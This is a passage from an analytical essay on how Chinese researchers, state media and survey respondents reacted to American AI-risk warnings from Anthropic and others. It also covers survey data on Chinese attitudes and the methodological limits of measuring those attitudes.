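The researchers at Fudan did discuss that warning. Their first piece on Anthropic in 2026, *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation* (Yao and Li, 2026), appeared on 28 February, a day after the US government broke with the company. It treats the quarrel as a contest over who defines the limits of safe AI. CGAIG's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) followed on 15 June. It examines an essay in which Amodei had just asked for compulsory outside testing of the largest models and for government power to block dangerous ones.

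The Fudan researchers granted that testing would help with the technical risks, but said a legal requirement would cost Anthropic little because it already did much of this work, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers would struggle to pay. Safety claims and commercial interests, they wrote, "can reinforce each other". This argument is better than the one in Science and Technology Daily because it holds even if Amodei is sincere. It is incomplete, though, because Amodei wanted the tests only for models above a certain level of computing power, and few universities could afford to train one.

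Two days later, the researchers at CGAIG analysed the pause proposal and explained why they thought it would fail. They argued that a company could train a model secretly in a private data centre, which would be harder for inspectors to detect than a missile silo. New models appear every few weeks or months, faster than diplomats could negotiate a treaty, and thousands of start-ups and laboratories would remain outside any agreement between the leading companies. The researchers also did not expect any state to limit its own capabilities voluntarily.

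In February 2025, Amodei had doubted a pause for much the same reason and concluded that the US needed a lead. The Fudan researchers favour broad international participation, and in May CGAIG had rejected "unilaterally defined 'security red lines'". But rules agreed at the United Nations would face the same difficulty as a pause, because inspectors still could not see into the data centres, and the Fudan researchers did not say how they would solve this.

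### Reactions to the Pentagon dispute

After the Pentagon punished Anthropic in early 2026 for refusing to loosen its limits on military use, the official outlet China Daily published *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (Yang, 2026), which called the company's stance "principled" and quoted experts on the dangers of autonomous weapons. One of them, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, said that punishing companies for keeping safety limits teaches the industry to put contracts first. He wanted governments to agree on a minimum of "meaningful human control" over the deadliest uses.

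Praising Anthropic was convenient in March 2026 because it also criticized the US military. Even so, an editor ordered to discredit the company would not have approved the word "principled".

The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* covers a wider range of commentary on the dispute, from social media to official outlets. Several commentators argued, much as the Takshashila paper did, that Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself by telling Washington that AI was vital to national security. Others noted that US officials have long said nobody can trust Chinese technology companies because Beijing can compel them to cooperate, yet the Pentagon was now trying to compel an American one. The Atlantic Council found this ironic but admitted that the contradiction was real.

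The American think tank concluded that the commentary reveals how "the Chinese political apparatus is seeking to frame the incident" for people at home, but its evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. It quotes a handful of commentators, leaves most of them unnamed and does not separate official outlets from private accounts when it describes the common themes. Similar articles could come from an instruction, but also from writers who all noticed the same obvious irony, which ChinaTalk had found ordinary users laughing at within days.

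### Is there a state-led narrative?

Duff wrote in May 2026 that there was "no coherent, state-led narrative around transformative AI in China". His evidence was that the four essays were freely accessible, that large technology and financial outlets covered them, and that the coverage was not systematically political. This shows that nobody was suppressing the subject, but it is weaker evidence that the state had no narrative of its own, since a government can promote one view without blocking others.

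The official texts of 2025 support him on superintelligence. Ding used the metaphors of brakes and a rhino, the July plan referred only to "controllability", and only the September framework dealt with AI that people might be unable to stop. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, went further in a 2025 article that used a "Chernobyl accident" in AI as a metaphor for the worst case and proposed safety thresholds to prevent one. None of these texts gives a date for superintelligence or explains what China would do if it arrived.

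The Chinese state consistently promotes the benefits of AI. In July 2026 the government released another plan, based on Xi's idea that AI should be an "international public good", according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026). The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* describes an official target for AI to reach 90% of Chinese society by 2030. It also reports that censors removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and that state media compared taxi drivers worried about their jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines. It suggests that officials may be silencing pessimists to protect the economic programme. If so, they seem more concerned about complaints over jobs and accidents than about essays warning of an AI catastrophe.

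Officials and state-linked writers have responded fairly consistently to American restrictions and accusations, so Duff's conclusion doesn't apply there. Guo objected to politicising technology in September 2025, and Liang and Hu repeated the objection. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry rejected new American charges of distillation on 9 September 2026, accusing Washington of politicising a normal technical practice and seeking "technological hegemony". A private WeChat account had used the same phrase against Amodei in February 2025. Both drew on language that Chinese officials had used for years in disputes over Huawei and chips.

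Duff's essays drew little of this language because they were mainly forecasts, and translations often left out their attacks on the Party. The Global Times editorial of September 2026 on Amodei's call to slow AI down was an exception, because it applied the language of the trade disputes to an argument about the danger of AI itself. If official outlets had treated *AI 2027* the same way in April 2025, Duff's case would have been much harder to make.

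## Surveys of the Chinese public, students and AI researchers

Official statements do not show how many Chinese citizens agree with them. Surveys can, but only on the question the pollsters asked. Writers on Chinese opinion often confuse three questions: whether people welcome AI, whether they think it could cause a catastrophe, and whether they think the American warnings are sincere. An engineer may use Claude every day, fear its successors and suspect Anthropic of wanting to hold China back. A taxi driver who hates AI for taking his passengers may never have heard of Anthropic.

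### Benefits and drawbacks

Pollsters have most often asked whether people welcome AI. Between 21 March and 4 April 2025, the French polling company Ipsos used online panels to ask 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes Chinese results that Ipsos may not have published itself, and reports a nine-point rise in agreement in China since 2022. Agreement there was 78% in 2022, the highest of any country in that year's poll, which puts the 2025 figure at about 87%. In the United States it was below 45%, according to the American magazine Asterisk.

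*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In China, 69% thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35% in the US, as The New York Times reported.

The Chinese figure is 18 points lower than Ipsos's, and wording probably explains most of the difference. Ipsos asked whether people agreed with a favourable statement, while Gillespie and colleagues counted separately those who thought benefits and risks were balanced. The two surveys' worldwide results, 59% and 42%, are almost as far apart, although the surveys did not cover the same set of countries.

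Chinese respondents to the Melbourne survey were also more likely than Americans to use AI intentionally (88% against 48%) and to be willing to trust its output at work (73% against 52%), according to figures quoted in Asterisk. A year later, Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of Chinese respondents were excited about AI, but 79% used AI tools even though they did not always trust them.

All these figures come from online panels, which Stanford HAI warns can over-represent younger, more urban and more educated people in emerging economies. In China, that would mean too few elderly villagers. But this is unlikely to account for the gap with the US. Even if the Ipsos panel represented only half of Chinese adults, the national figure would fall from 87% to 45% only if no more than 3% of the other half saw more benefits than drawbacks.

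The surveys provide less evidence about reactions to the American warnings. The Melbourne interviews ended in mid-January 2025, before Amodei published his essay on DeepSeek, and the Ipsos interviews ended the day after *AI 2027* came out. Neither could have recorded people's opinions after Chinese outlets covered that scenario.

### Why the answers are so favourable

People in China may like AI because they encounter useful applications of it. The New York Times mentions driverless taxis in more than a dozen cities and medical chatbots that help patients avoid hospital queues. Asterisk adds that earlier technology improved ordinary life quickly. China had no high-speed rail in 2003 and about 50,000 kilometres of it in 2025, and mobile payments reached people who had never had a bank card.

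Politics also plays a part. Chinese schools teach that the late Qing dynasty closed the country off and missed the industrial revolution, and that foreign powers then defeated and humiliated it. The usual summary is *luohou jiu yao aida* (落后就要挨打), "those who fall behind get beaten", which Mao Zedong adapted in 1956 from a remark by Stalin. Someone who accepts this lesson may call AI beneficial because the nation needs it, whatever it does to their own job. They would also have reason to distrust a foreigner who recommends slowing down, although the surveys did not test that.

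An article in the magazine Asterisk argues that much of the apparent enthusiasm for AI is fear. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. In the Tiexi district of Shenyang, in the north-east, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost theirs. Officials presented the change as inevitable, and many people concluded that those who failed to adapt had themselves to blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, the belief that whoever misses the present opportunity has missed everything. Learning English was once the last bus, and later it was programming. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses.

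On this account, a respondent who agrees that AI has more benefits than drawbacks may love it or see no way to avoid it. The magazine notes that 95% of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI, while 49% believed it would replace jobs. The magazine is right that the usual survey questions can't distinguish enthusiasm from resignation.

The fear explanation does not fit well with answers to another Ipsos question, which asked whether AI products made people nervous. In 2025, Chinese respondents were among the most excited in the world, but fewer than half said they were nervous, compared with 52% worldwide. Chinese respondents may be reluctant to say they are nervous, but 63% of Indians, who were almost as excited in 2026, said they were.

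Chinese history also cannot be the main cause of an attitude that is common elsewhere. Gillespie and colleagues found the same combination of high use, trust and optimism in India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The difference between emerging and advanced economies remained after they controlled for age and education. A broader cause, such as the recent arrival of useful digital services, would fit more of these countries than the fall of the Qing or the layoffs of the 1990s. The lessons of Chinese history may still help explain why China ranks near the top of the group. Comparing the north-east with the Pearl River Delta, where the same market reforms made many people rich, would be a good test of the "last bus" account.

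### Students on extinction and a pause

People can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still fear that it will end in catastrophe. Gillespie and colleagues found that four in five people worldwide were concerned about harm from AI, and that concerns were similar across countries. The harms they summarise are mostly everyday ones, such as misinformation, lost privacy and lost jobs. Sixth Tone's *Surge in Chinese Students Using AI for Academic Edge* reports that a majority of university students in a China Youth Daily survey also worried about unfair competition, misinformation and breaches of copyright.

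The most direct evidence on views about catastrophe comes from students at two elite universities. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. They recruited the students through each university's "Treehole", an online forum open only to current students, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each. They took several questions from American polls, mostly from about a year earlier, which allows a rough comparison with American opinion.

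| Question | Students in Beijing | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pause large AI systems for at least six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51% to 61% for, 19% to 25% against |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | 44% thought it very or somewhat likely |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% | 67% |
| Little or no worry about AI's effects on daily life | 49% | 72% |
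| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 55% to 82%, depending on the wording |
| Place of AI in a list of possible causes of extinction | Last | Last |

The students were less worried than Americans about extinction, but more of them worried about AI in their own lives. This doesn't fit the common view that Chinese people are less worried about AI than Americans. The comparison is loose because the students attended China's best universities while the Americans were adults of all kinds, and because answers about extinction depend heavily on wording. When another American pollster asked about the next 10 or 50 years instead of the indefinite future, fewer people expected AI to cause extinction.

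Corvino and Li also asked which dangers of AI worried the students most. Surveillance and loss of privacy came first, with 27% of first choices, and existential risk came second, although only 17% of the students thought AI could threaten humanity. Some students who considered extinction very unlikely may have ranked it first because it would be the worst danger on the list.

The results also show that one opinion cannot be reliably inferred from another. Since 80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm and 35% supported a pause, at least 15% must have held both views. At least half of those who supported a pause did not agree that AI could threaten humanity, and may have wanted time to deal with surveillance or unemployment.

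### Researchers and the 2023 pause letter

There is much less evidence on researchers. The best-known Chinese scientists who have warned about AI speak only for themselves, and a 2023 survey reached rather few of their colleagues. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports an anonymous online questionnaire about the American open letter that called for a six-month pause. The Beijing centre had 566 responses by 4 April, within a week of the date it gives for the letter. It doesn't explain how it found the respondents, but 92% of them already knew about giant AI models, so they were hardly typical of the public.

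About 27% supported a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. A further 31% were opposed, and 30% did not believe a pause would work. Zeng Yi, a co-author, supports a pause, but most respondents did not. Supporters' reasons included loss of control and the end of humanity, but also unemployment and misuse, so, as with the students, supporting a pause did not always mean fearing catastrophe. Of all respondents, 86% expected large models to have a positive effect on society.

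Among people who worked on large models, 46% opposed the pause and 81% wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for models that serve the public. The exact percentages are consistent with a group of 70 people. With a group that small, the 46% would have a margin of error of about 12 points in either direction, even if the centre had picked people at random.

Another survey by the centre, which Corvino and Li cite, found that 76% of students and scholars in AI-related fields thought "strong AI" was achievable, though most did not expect it before 2050. Strong AI covers both AGI and superintelligence. Believing that such a system is possible does not imply a view on whether people could control it.

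These surveys of students and researchers are all older than the American texts of 2025, so they can't show whether *AI 2027*, or the much better models that followed, made anyone more afraid.

### Whether the Americans mean it

None of these surveys included a question about whether American warnings about AI are sincere, so they don't measure what share of Chinese people, or of Chinese researchers, see the warnings as anti-China.

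The 2023 questionnaire came closest to measuring Chinese responses to American warnings, though it was not designed to do so. Some respondents, in their own words, dismissed the call for a pause as "just a show", but the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence does not report how many. It reports that 0.15% of participants thought large models were dangerous as a tool of competition between nations, but that is less than one person out of 566.

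Corvino and Li mention observers who think that Western "AI doomerism" may be an attempt to hold back poorer countries, but they did not ask the students about this view. In their survey, 61% of the students disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the US. Students could give that answer whether they trusted American scientists or thought American hostility was the main danger.

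In 2025, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the US to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was 37%, according to Stanford HAI. Answers to the same question from people in China would be more relevant here, although someone may distrust the US government and still believe Anthropic's warnings.

A direct survey question about the warnings would be hard to write. Many respondents would never have heard of them, or would know them from summaries that left China out. A yes-or-no question would also group people who think Amodei is lying with those who think he is honestly afraid but still serves American policy.

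Respondents would have reason to be careful, too. Corvino and Li kept the answers anonymous but needed the students' WeChat IDs to pay them. They considered two questions political, one on regulation and one on cooperation with the US, and a majority gave the Chinese government's preferred answer to each. The students may have been sincere, since Americans also support regulation. But defending Amodei is riskier than accusing him, so a direct question would probably overstate how common the anti-China reading is.

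A list experiment could reduce this problem. Half the respondents see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus the sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so the pollster can't tell which ones. If the averages are 1.6 and 1.9, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. The method needs a large sample because the difference between two averages is less certain than a percentage from a direct question.

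*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", which would cause trouble in any version. Gillespie and colleagues had one translator put their questions into each language and another translate them back into English. This method catches many mistakes but might miss the ambiguity, because "AI *anquan*" can be translated back as "AI safety" even if Chinese respondents understand it as national security. A respondent who took the American warnings to be about national security could call them self-interested without doubting that AI is dangerous. Corvino and Li had a similar difficulty with "transformative AI", which they couldn't translate literally and replaced with the Chinese for "frontier AI".

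### Why posts cannot replace a poll

Posts on Zhihu or WeChat are much easier to collect than survey answers, but the share of posts expressing a view can differ from the share of people who hold it. If ten people in a group of 100 hold the anti-China reading and write five posts a month each, while the other 90 write one each, the ten produce 50 of the 140 posts. A view held by 10% of the group then appears in about 36% of its posts.

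If the other 90 then dropped half of their posts for fear of the censors, the share would rise to 53% without anyone changing their mind.

In general, if a share p of the group holds a view and posts r times as often as everyone else, the view's share of the posts is

pr / (pr + 1 − p)

An observer who finds the view in 36% of posts can't infer what share of people hold it without knowing how often they post compared with everyone else. The share is about 10% if they post five times as often, 36% if they post equally often, and about 53% if they post half as often.

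Readers angered by *AI 2027* could plausibly be five times as likely as other readers to write an answer on Zhihu, where very few readers reply to a thread. This would be true if one in 1,000 of the angered readers wrote an answer and one in 5,000 of the others did.
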